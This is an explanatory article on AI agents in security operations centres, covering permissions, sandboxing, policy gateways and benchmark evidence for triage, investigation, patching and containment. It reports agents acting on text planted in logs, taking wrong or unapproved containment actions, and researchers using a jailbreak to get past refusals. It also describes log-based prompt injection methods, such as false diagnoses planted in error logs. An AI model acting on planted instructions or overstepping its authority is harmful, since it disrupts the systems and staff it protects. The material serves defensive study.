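# AI agents in security operations: permissions, isolation and assurance

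## What a security agent is and why its access matters

A security agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling software tools to carry out a security task. The model reads and produces text, and the tools are ordinary programs that search records, look up machines or switch things off. Organisations use these agents to investigate alerts, find and patch vulnerabilities, and act against suspected intruders. How much harm an agent can do when it goes wrong depends largely on its access, meaning which tools it has and which machines those tools can reach.

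The work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the SOC's role as limiting the damage from attacks that have got past the preventive controls.

### From log line to alert

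Machines and networks constantly produce records of log-ins, programs starting, connections opening and antivirus warnings. These records are called telemetry. An attacker can write parts of it by choosing a file name or typing a made-up user name into a log-in form, because that text will later appear in a log.

No team can read all of this, so the SOC runs a SIEM (security information and event management) tool. As David S explains in *To SOC or not to SOC?*, the tool correlates logs, checks them against rules and produces alerts for analysts to sort. A rule might fire whenever a word processor starts a command interpreter, which seldom happens for a legitimate reason. The quality of the alerts depends on what the SIEM collects. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12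 directory servers, the machines that hold its user accounts, and so misses activity on the other two. More often, teams collect too much, the rules fire on harmless activity, and analysts miss the real alert among hundreds of false alarms.

In tier-1 triage, the first sorting of alerts, an analyst either closes each alert or passes it up for deeper investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so closing the wrong one can let an attack continue unseen. The power to close alerts therefore matters, even though closing one changes nothing on any machine.

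### Playbooks and agents

SOCs automated part of their response with playbooks well before language models arrived. A playbook is a script of response steps, written in advance, that runs the same way each time. If the SIEM reports known malware on a machine, the playbook might quarantine the machine, block its traffic and revoke its user's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured automated response platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an incident and isolate the systems involved, disrupting the service they provide.

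An agent can pursue follow-up questions that the author of a playbook did not think of. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the order of the steps. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order in code beforehand, even if a language model performs some of the steps. An agent chooses its own steps and adapts to intermediate results.

Real systems fall at various points between the two. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes one near the middle. A first model call receives the alert and an overview of the network logs, then picks up to four ready-made database queries, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. A second call summarises the results. A third reads only the summary and returns one of four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need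 of further investigation. The last verdict starts another pass, but the experiment was limited to two passes to keep it simple. According to the paper, the loop would otherwise need a proper stopping condition. One of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested gives the model more freedom. The model sees the result of each search before choosing the next, up to a limit of five, and decides when it has enough information to close or escalate the case.

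A SOC manager can read a playbook before switching it on and know every step it could take. An attacker might stage the pattern that triggers it, but cannot make it do anything outside its script. An agent has no such script, so a manager trying to limit the harm it could do can know in advance only which tools it has and what each one can reach.

### An example agent, and one turn of its loop

The worked examples from here on use one hypothetical agent. A company has 1,000 machines and has bought a security agent to protect 400 of them, the office laptops. The agent reads alerts and the telemetry behind them, and it can take three containment actions, which are steps against a suspected intrusion. It can isolate a machine (cut it off from the network), kill a process (stop a running program), or quarantine a file (move it to where nothing can open it).

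Suppose an alert arrives about laptop 212. A word processor there has started a command interpreter, which then connected to an internet address that no other machine in the company has ever contacted. The software around the model assembles the model's input: the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the alert. The model produces text in reply. Part of it may be reasoning, for instance that the document could carry a malicious macro and that the interpreter's next steps would settle the matter. Part of it is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that other software do something:

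`search_events(machine="laptop-212", minutes_before=25, minutes_after=5)`

(Eilertsen and colleagues used the same half-hour window in their experiments.) The surrounding software, not the model, runs this search. It reads the request, runs it under the agent's account, and adds the resulting records to the model's input, which completes one turn. On the next turn, the model processes the instructions, alert and records together and produces either another tool call or a verdict. If the records show the interpreter downloading a program and running it, the next call may well be `isolate_machine("laptop-212")`.

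The agent acts only through tool calls, so software outside the model can inspect each call and refuse it. The tools' output is a weakness because it enters the same text as the company's instructions.

### Permissions, and deputies who misuse them

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that gave the field much of its vocabulary, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. Permissions belong to an identity, which here is the account that the agent's tool calls run under. The example agent's account might have permission to read alerts from laptop 212 but not to isolate the laptop.

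Under the principle of least privilege, described in the same paper, an identity should get only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote the principle for every program and every user of a system, so it covers a security agent. For example, the company could let the agent isolate laptop 212 while the investigation of that laptop is open, and withdraw that right when the case closes.

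An identity is over-permissioned when it has more permissions than its task needs. Suppose the company gives the agent an account that can take three actions on each of its 1,000 machines. The account then has 3,000 permissions, but the agent needs only 1,200 of them to protect the laptops. The other 1,800 normally go unused, but they could cause harm if the agent confuses one machine's name with another's or if someone else gains control of the agent.

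Security people call the second case a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with less access induces to use its greater access for them. The phrase comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The operators had let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write debugging output to it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

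Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its owner and its user, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He also notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody added a permission.

An up-to-date version appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six agencies from five countries published in 2026. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider had the right to request that.

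Unlike the insider, an attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to talk to the agent. The attacker plants text in data the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. For the example agent, this text could be a file name on a compromised laptop that reads like an order from the SOC to isolate the mail server. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse".

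In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that prompt injection has no cure like the one for SQL injection. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this by passing the text through a separate channel that the database never treats as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for data. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies. He grants that training a model to favour its real instructions, or marking which parts of the input are data, makes attacks harder, but he advises wariness of any product that claims to stop them. A SOC that takes this view has to plan for a successful injection, and the damage will then depend on the agent's tools.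 He estimates that the worst case is the same as giving the attacker those tools directly.

### Why a security agent is the hard case

David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is attractive for an assistant that summarises email, because a stranger has no right to delete the user's files, and an assistant reading the stranger's message shouldn't have that right either.

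The example agent could not do its job under this rule. The telemetry from laptop 212 includes the intruder's file names and commands, and perhaps a whole script the intruder wrote. The intruder has no right to isolate machines, so the agent would lose that right on reading the evidence, just when it needs to use it. A security agent must read material that attackers can write, and it needs powerful tools to be of much use. Most of the technical measures that SOCs can take are meant to limit the risk of combining the two.

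A SOC could avoid the combination by giving the agent read-only access. The tools in the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built work this way. They retrieve alerts, search events for a user or an address, count events, and pick out unusual patterns, but they don't change anything on a machine. This prevents the worst outcomes, though a read-only agent may still close an alert that mattered. It also slows the response, because a person who must approve each isolation by hand at three in the morning can't keep pace with attackers who have automated their work. The Australian Signals Directorate, discussing playbooks, lists keeping pace with such attackers as a benefit of automated response.

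The Australian Signals Directorate's later guidance, produced by six agencies, says organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Isolating one receptionist's laptop for an hour might qualify, but isolating a payroll server would not. An agent with an account that works on all 1,000 machines can do either.

### What an identity may do, and what code can reach

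Permissions are one of the two main ways to limit the damage. The other is isolation, which concerns what running code can physically get at, whichever identity it runs under. (Cutting a suspect laptop off from the network is also called isolating it; the context will show which is which.)

The usual way to isolate an agent's work is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. If the example agent needs to decode the script it found on laptop 212, it should do so in a sandbox that contains the script and little else. Traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress. If the decoded script tries to send the company's alert records to an outside server, it will fail if the sandbox allows no egress. The six agencies list network egress among the actions a person should approve.

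A policy gateway is software that sits at the other boundary, between the model and its tools. It checks each tool call against written rules and allows or refuses it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a small prototype in which a governance layer restricts a triage agent to read-only actions and logs every decision. For the example agent, the gateway could keep the list of 400 laptops and refuse any `isolate_machine` call that names something else, whatever reasoning came with the call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want such a check on every request. If a system decides what an agent may do only once, at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an outdated permission.

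An agent needs both a sandbox and limited permissions, because even a flawless version of one does not make the other unnecessary. Suppose the example agent runs in a flawless sandbox, but its account covers all 1,000 machines. An injected instruction leads it to issue a call to isolate the mail server. The sandbox works as designed and lets the call through, because the call uses a valid account and the route that the company opened for tool calls. The mail server goes offline. Now suppose the agent has no sandbox, but its permissions are flawless and its account can touch only the 400 laptops. The agent runs the intruder's script on an ordinary server where an administrator once left a password in a file. The script reads the password and logs in as the administrator, so the rules on the agent's account no longer apply.

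Tighter isolation does not remove the need for permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests keeping the SIEM and its logs in a segregated enclave, for instance one that only lets log traffic in, but cautions that a response platform inside the same enclave may have few ways to respond. To isolate a laptop, an agent needs a path to it, so the company has to open one and use permissions to limit what the agent can do over that path.

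## What security teams give to agents, and how well agents do it

Security teams give agents six main jobs, ranging roughly from reading alerts, which requires the least access, to changing machines that people are using, which requires the most. Evidence of how well agents do these jobs comes from benchmarks with known answers, studies of working SOCs, and vendors' accounts of their own products. Benchmark scores may not predict performance on a live network, and vendors choose which results to publish.

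### Summarising and triaging alerts

Summarising needs the least access. The model receives an alert, a case file or a stack of reports about current attackers, and produces text that a person reads before acting on it. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations and asked them to rate possible uses of language models by impact and feasibility. Report writing and summarising rated high on both. One engineer's SOC was testing automated report text at the time of the interview and later put it into production.

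Kramer and colleagues at Google ran controlled experiments on incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) report the results in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. Summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries became more readable and consistent and took less effort. Microsoft has also published a randomised trial of its own product, Copilot for Security (Edelman and colleagues, 2024). Google and Microsoft both sell AI to security teams, so a SOC has good reason to want independent replication.

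Triage requires a verdict. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a benchmark called SIABench, and part of it consists of 135 network alerts. The researchers ran two common intrusion detectors, with their standard free rules, over public recordings of network traffic whose labels mark the attacks. This produced 55 alerts about real attacks and 80 false alarms. For each alert, the agent received the alert's text and a segment of the recording, could run command-line tools on it, and had to decide whether the alert was real. Adding up the two sets of recordings gives these scores:

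| Model | Real attacks recognised (of 55) | False alarms dismissed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but it dismissed three of the 55 real attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed one. With so few attacks, that gap could easily be luck. If the company with the example agent got 1,000 harmless alerts and one real one in a week, analysts would have to look at about 88 false alarms at Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate. At GPT-5's rate, they would see few if any false alarms, but the agent would have roughly a one in 18 chance of closing the real alert.

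Most of the practitioners interviewed would accept the extra work. They wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief told Thurner and colleagues.

Live networks also contain harmless activity that looks like an attack to anyone who doesn't know the company. One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. SIABench's alerts come from laboratory traffic rather than a particular company's network, so it does not test for this. Another practitioner had a better experience with phishing. This analyst's SOC built a tool to analyse more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filter, and the analyst was "pleasantly surprised" by the results, though this is an impression rather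 than a score.

### Investigating incidents

An investigating agent receives more evidence than a triage agent, including traffic recordings, copies of a machine's memory and suspicious files, along with tools to analyze it. The agent reports what the attacker did, and a person uses that report to decide how to respond. The agent still changes nothing on the company's machines, but it needs a sandbox for opening hostile files.

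The larger part of SIABench tests this job with 25 scenarios and 229 questions, taken from platforms that train junior analysts. The agent works in a Linux virtual machine and handles one question at a time. To look for a port scan (an attacker probing a machine for open services), the agent runs a command-line program that lists the contents of a traffic recording. Another model call condenses the output, and the agent uses the summary to plan its next command. The agent repeats this process until it answers, gives up or runs out of turns. Jajodia and colleagues reworded questions that gave too much away. For example, instead of asking which address had carried out the port scan, they asked whether there was any evidence of one and, if so, where it came from.

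Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models. It answered an average of 82% of the questions in a scenario, but all of them in only 8 of the 25 scenarios. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved 5 scenarios. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 7% and solved none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 8 of 25 scenarios, mostly because each scenario has about nine questions. If each answer had an independent 82% chance of being right, all nine would be right about one time in six (0.82⁹ ≈ 0.17). The model managed nearly one in three, probably because its errors cluster. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic also fails the later questions about that PDF. Later findings in a real investigation also depend on earlier ones, so a high score per question is weak evidence that the final account is right.

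Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on about 18% of the questions. In more than 60% of those failures it confidently gave a wrong answer, and in the rest it gave up or ran out of turns. A SOC would prefer the second kind of failure, because an analyst can see that the work is unfinished. The model correctly answered all the questions about reconnaissance, where the attacker's probing leaves an obvious pattern. It got 74% right on questions about how the attacker avoided detection, which often require decoding deliberately scrambled material.

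These scores may overstate the agents' ability. A list of questions guides the investigation, which wouldn't be available in a real intrusion. GPT-5 also stopped on some scenarios with policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A SOC using the same model as sold would have to deal with the refusals. Solutions to the exercises are also available online and could be in the training data. To reduce this risk, the researchers paraphrased the scenarios and renamed the files, then tested GPT-5 on four exercises published after its training data ended. It answered 17 of the 20 questions. However, current models would probably do better, because the tested models are from 2025 or earlier and scores have been climbing quickly (GPT-4o averaged only 58%).

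There is less evidence from working SOCs. For six months in 2025, Hahn and colleagues placed two doctoral students in the SOC of a multinational company, where the students and analysts built language-model tools together. One tool takes the logs of an incident, looks up relevant passages in the company's playbooks and earlier reports, and drafts an explanation of the cause. The model is instructed to write that information is unavailable instead of guessing. Confidentiality rules required the model to run on the company's own infrastructure, where the students could get only part of one graphics processor, so they chose Mistral 7B, a small open model.

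Analysts were sceptical at first but kept using the tools. A new recruit said they started investigations with the root-cause tool and that it saved a lot of time. The study is good evidence of adoption at one company. Whether investigations improved is much less certain, because the researchers did not run controlled measurements of speed or accuracy.

Singh and colleagues, whose work Thurner and colleagues cite, examined logs of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at another SOC sent to a general-purpose model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding something they were looking at, and 31% of the queries were about what a command meant. They seldom asked the model to make a high-stakes decision.

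### Hunting for intruders

Threat hunting means searching for intruders when no alert has fired. A hunter starts from a report about an attacker's methods and searches the company's telemetry for traces of them. This requires read access to far more data than investigating a single alert does. The model usually translates the hunter's plain-English questions into the SIEM's query language, and the hunter reads the records the SIEM returns.

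Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues praised the assistants that vendors build into their SIEMs, while others found that general-purpose chatbots frequently wrote incorrect queries. Hahn and colleagues saw a vendor's assistant that had no access to some of the company's important logs, so it could only produce queries similar to the examples in the vendor's online documentation. At first, the students' own query builder had no place to enter the details of an alert, so the model filled in generic or invented values. Use of the tool increased after the students added a separate box for log data and the SOC director told analysts to contribute queries from their own work.

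A wrong query is hard to spot in threat hunting because one that searches the wrong field may return nothing, just as a correct query would on a clean network. To tell the difference, someone has to read the query and understand it, but one security chief liked the SIEM's assistant because "I don't need any technical knowledge" to use it.

Models can also help find gaps in detection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests having a model review log samples for things an attacker could do without setting off an alert, so that the SOC can improve its rules.

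### Finding and patching vulnerabilities

A patching agent reads source code and writes changes to it. The largest test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

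The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs written in C and Java. For each flaw, a system could submit an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program, and a patch that removed it without breaking the program. The organisers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs, so a patch that stopped only one version of an attack could fail. Most systems combined language models with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it malfunction. The models often wrote small scripts to generate promising inputs for the fuzzers.

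Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The totals count a flaw if any team found it, so an organisation that adopts only one of the systems should expect lower figures.

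The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. Six of the 18 were in C programs, but all 11 patches were for Java, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Patches took an average of 45 minutes. DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task is an average over every kind of successful submission, including verdicts on whether a code scanner's warning was right, so it is not the average cost of a patch.

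Teams that gave their models more freedom did not clearly get better results. Trail of Bits, which came second, set most of its workflow in advance, used language models only where traditional tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Theori, which came third, gave its agents as much autonomy as it could. Team Atlanta won by running many independent methods side by side, including eight patching agents. One contest can't settle whether autonomy helps, but these results give a company no reason to assume that the most autonomous patching agent will write the best patches.

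The work also needs little access to the outside world. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed to build the software. In other respects the contest was easier than ordinary work, because most of the planted flaws resembled historical ones and every scored program came with a harness, a small piece of code that lets a fuzzer feed test inputs to the program.

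Developers of CodeMender, Google DeepMind's patching agent, said that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes within six months, some in projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) said it was increasing submissions gradually to maintain quality. Acceptance by the projects' maintainers is an outside check on the fixes, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number submitted.

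Google has since turned CodeMender from a research project into a managed product for businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google has also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software, so that maintainers can receive a proposed fix with a bug report. In the commercial product, language models check that a fix preserves the program's behavior, and developers then review, approve and apply it, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. An agent used this way does not need the right to put its changes into production.

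### Testing defences

Some teams use agents to attack their own organisation and find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In one version of this work, the agent only does analysis. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a red team (a group that plays the attacker) giving a model the company's system designs, account relationships and known weaknesses. The model works out how an intruder could attack by combining minor problems, such as a harmless-looking misconfiguration, an account with excessive permissions and a small software flaw. People then decide what to fix first.

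The Directorate's scenario gives this model "relatively broad permissions", but the Directorate and its partner agencies have advised against ever giving an agent broad access. The two are easier to reconcile if the permissions are read-only. Even then, an intruder could use the agent's output to find their way around the systems it describes, so the SOC would have to protect that output as carefully as the systems themselves.

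In a penetration test, the agent tries to break into the target. It surveys the target, picks attack tools, reads their output and changes its approach when an attempt fails. It produces a list of weaknesses with proof that they can be exploited, but any attempt could disrupt a machine or reach one outside the agreed scope. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that the final success rate doesn't show whether the agent stayed within that scope. It concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

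Individual testers already take shortcuts with ordinary chatbots. One red teamer told Thurner and colleagues about having a model write a script to stress-test a network device instead of first studying its documentation. An engineer in the same study warned that people must understand such scripts before running them on a customer's systems.

### Taking containment actions

Containment requires the most dangerous access of the six jobs. The agent acts on a verdict by isolating a machine, locking an account or blocking an address. A person may approve the action first or learn of it only afterwards.

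If the example agent isolated the laptop behind every alert it judged to be real, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rate on SIABench, it would needlessly take up to 88 of the 400 laptops offline in the week with 1,000 harmless alerts. If it only triaged alerts, the same errors would take up some of its colleagues' reading time. SIABench did not test containment, so its scores don't cover other mistakes, such as isolating the wrong machine or acting more drastically than the evidence warrants.

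Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues disagreed about whether to allow automatic containment. One analyst considered it too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous and pointed out that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. They probably had different mistakes in mind, as an account lock is easy to undo, but a manager in the same study worried about a model isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response, including the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

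The Australian Signals Directorate gives similarly conflicting guidance. It wants human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolating even one laptop changes its state. It also suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once, at machine speed, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. A SOC that strictly requires approval for every state-changing action will lose much of that speed.

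### How much organisations already allow

Many organisations have not waited for this evidence. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, from October 2026, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The survey comes from Illumio, a security vendor that sells software to restrict which systems can reach each other. Illumio therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that agents have too much access.

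In the survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That figure covers AI across the business, not only in the SOC. About three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A company that can do the first but not the second might know that the example agent's account can read the alert logs and isolate laptops, but be unable to find out which tool call took laptop 212 offline on Tuesday night, or which records the model had received just before.

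Three in four organisations reported at least one security issue or warning sign involving AI in the past year. That category is loose, but about a quarter of respondents said specifically that an agent had started an action nobody had approved. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. Yet an explicit definition of what an agent may do comes last in Help Net Security's ranking of the controls they rely on, with only a quarter of respondents naming it among their two main controls.

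## How a security agent comes to take a harmful action

A security agent may take a harmful action because an attacker planted misleading text in its telemetry, because the model misjudged genuine evidence, or because it pursued its goal in a way nobody intended. The resulting tool call can look the same in all three cases. If the example agent isolates the finance director's laptop for no good reason, the SOC has to find out why, because filtering out an attacker's text won't fix an agent that acts on too little evidence.

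### Text planted in the logs

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) traced how text planted in a log entry led to a harmful repair. They targeted agents for AIOps, the use of AI to diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Much like security agents, these agents start when they receive an alert, search telemetry, and choose an action.

The attacker in the study can only use the target's public interface, such as a website. The attacker sends requests that the application can't handle, and the application logs the errors along with part of each request, including text the attacker wrote. The errors also set off an alert, which starts the agent. In the experiments, the alert required more than 100 web errors within a minute. When the agent retrieves the logs, the attacker's text enters the model's input. The text contains a false explanation for the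 errors and a supposed fix. The agent accepts the explanation and proposes the fix, or carries it out if it has the necessary access. In one demonstration, the fix was to install web server software from a source the attacker had named, which would let the attacker run code on the server.

The agent in that demonstration also looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in the diagnosis. A person who had to approve the repair would therefore see accurate, non-public information in the report, which makes the false part easier to believe.

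Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three sample applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, running each of the 36 combinations five times. On average, the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. The more elaborate agent design running on GPT-4.1 still did so in 82.2%. The applications had no real fault during these trials, so the only alternative to the false explanation was the true one, that somebody was flooding the site with bad requests. A genuine fault might have distracted some agents from the planted text.

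The attack's success depended heavily on the kind of text planted. Ten ordinary prompt injections, which openly tell the model to drop its task, all failed when substituted for the false diagnoses, and the agent recognised an attack in more than half of those trials. Modern models are trained to resist such open orders, but a false diagnosis gives no order and offers the kind of answer the agent is looking for. It also looks harmless, and the best filter caught only 15% of the planted texts.

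The researchers' proposed defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's words before the model receives them. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends a harmless marker word through every input it can find in the application, then searches the telemetry for that word. It builds a template for each record where the marker appears, since an outsider can write there, and from then on replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still follow one user through the logs. None of the attacks worked against agents with this protection. On 12 ordinary fault-handling tasks, each run three times, an agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

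AIOpsShield can miss an input that the set-up did not find, or a record with no regular structure. A more basic problem for a SOC is that the defence relies on outsiders' text being of little use for finding faults. That is plausible when the fault is a wrong port number, but on laptop 212 the outsider's text is the evidence, and an agent that sees only "Command#7" can't tell whether the command was malicious. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to SOC agents, though they did not test any, and the defence probably carries over less well.

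Some newer models resist planted text much better. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in realistic cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models whose job was to investigate and fix problems. Shah tested each model five times on each of 32 planted texts. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. When Shah instructed the models to investigate without fixing anything, the rate was below 2% for every model except Llama.

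No successes in 160 trials is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a true success rate of 2%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Shah also wrote the texts by hand and did not adapt them to each model, whereas a determined attacker would. Noticing an attack also did not always stop a model from acting on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

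An agent with no tools can still do damage by misleading analysts. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in simulated attack records and had GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, label or summarise them. Without defences, text that falsely claimed the authority of SOC staff led the model to label 68% of the malicious records benign. Marking the fields as untrusted data cut this to 15%.

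Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's structure spoiled 96% of them without defences, and 38% even when the model could only choose among fixed templates. The undefended summaries left out the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act, without calling it benign outright, so an automatic check for the word "benign" would have missed the problem. A current model would probably do better, but summarising is one of the jobs that SOCs most readily hand over to AI.

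An attacker can also use the logs to raise a false alarm. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that analysts may receive invented signs of an intrusion from a system they trust because its other findings are accurate. Such signs could point the example agent to laptops the intruder never touched, and the agent would then cut off the company's own staff.

### Errors of judgement

Suppose the example agent learns that a machine at an internal address contacted a malicious server at 9:00. The company's network periodically reassigns addresses among laptops. At 9:00 the address belonged to laptop 212, but by 9:40 it belongs to laptop 87. The agent looks up the current holder and isolates laptop 87, leaving laptop 212 connected. It makes this mistake even though every record it read was accurate and nobody tried to deceive it.

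Old records can also mislead an agent. Shah gave the same eight models ten harmless logs, some of which described incidents that staff had already resolved and the steps they had taken. Llama 3.3 70B issued a command that the test classed as dangerous in 44% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The test identified dangerous commands by simple patterns, so a few of them may have been reasonable. But an agent that treats a record of a past repair as instructions is dangerous even without an attacker.

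A model may also invent a detail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a scenario where overloaded agents produce made-up outputs and other agents accept them as true. In a SOC, an invented machine name could match a real machine. Requiring a citation to a log record for every claim would expose some inventions, but agents don't cite evidence consistently. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents investigate intrusions and cite log records for their findings. When the agents had only the logs from individual machines, the overall share of attacker actions they documented properly fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But they no longer gave enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had documented before, even though that evidence was still available. Gains on other actions presumably offset most of the loss.

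Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested whether agents take containment actions too readily. In this simulation, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to send it out. The agent has 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset users' accounts and file a report. Containment scores depend on what the agent did, whatever its report claims. Barnes ran 40 episodes with each of four models:

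| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The third column, which Barnes calls a false positive rate, is the share of episodes with at least one wrong action. GPT-5.2 took a wrong action in 82.5% of episodes, but that does not mean 82.5% of its actions were wrong. All four models took roughly three wrong actions for every seven right ones. When they acted, they correctly identified the real threat. The harm came from additional actions, such as isolating a machine that had nothing to do with the intrusion.

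Claude Sonnet 4.5's lower error rate, which makes it seem the most careful of the four models, comes largely from acting less often. It took no containment action in 37.5% of episodes, and these were also failures because every episode included a real attack. When it did act, it made at least one mistake in 72% of episodes (45 ÷ 62.5), compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek 3.2.

These figures are reason for concern about how readily the models act, but they don't predict how often agents would act this way in a working SOC. The sample is small, and Barnes gives the number of standard-difficulty test scenarios as 20 in one place and 40 in another. No human analysts worked through the same episodes for comparison. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use these tools.

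Every episode also contained planted text, so errors of judgement alone don't explain all the wrong actions. Models acted on a name or address found only in the planted text 15% to 25% of the time when that text was tailored to the incident, and at most 7% of the time when it was a crude order. Those rates are well below the rates of wrong containment, so planted text probably explains only part of the problem, although it may have influenced the models in ways this measure doesn't catch.

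### Why most of an accurate agent's flags can be wrong

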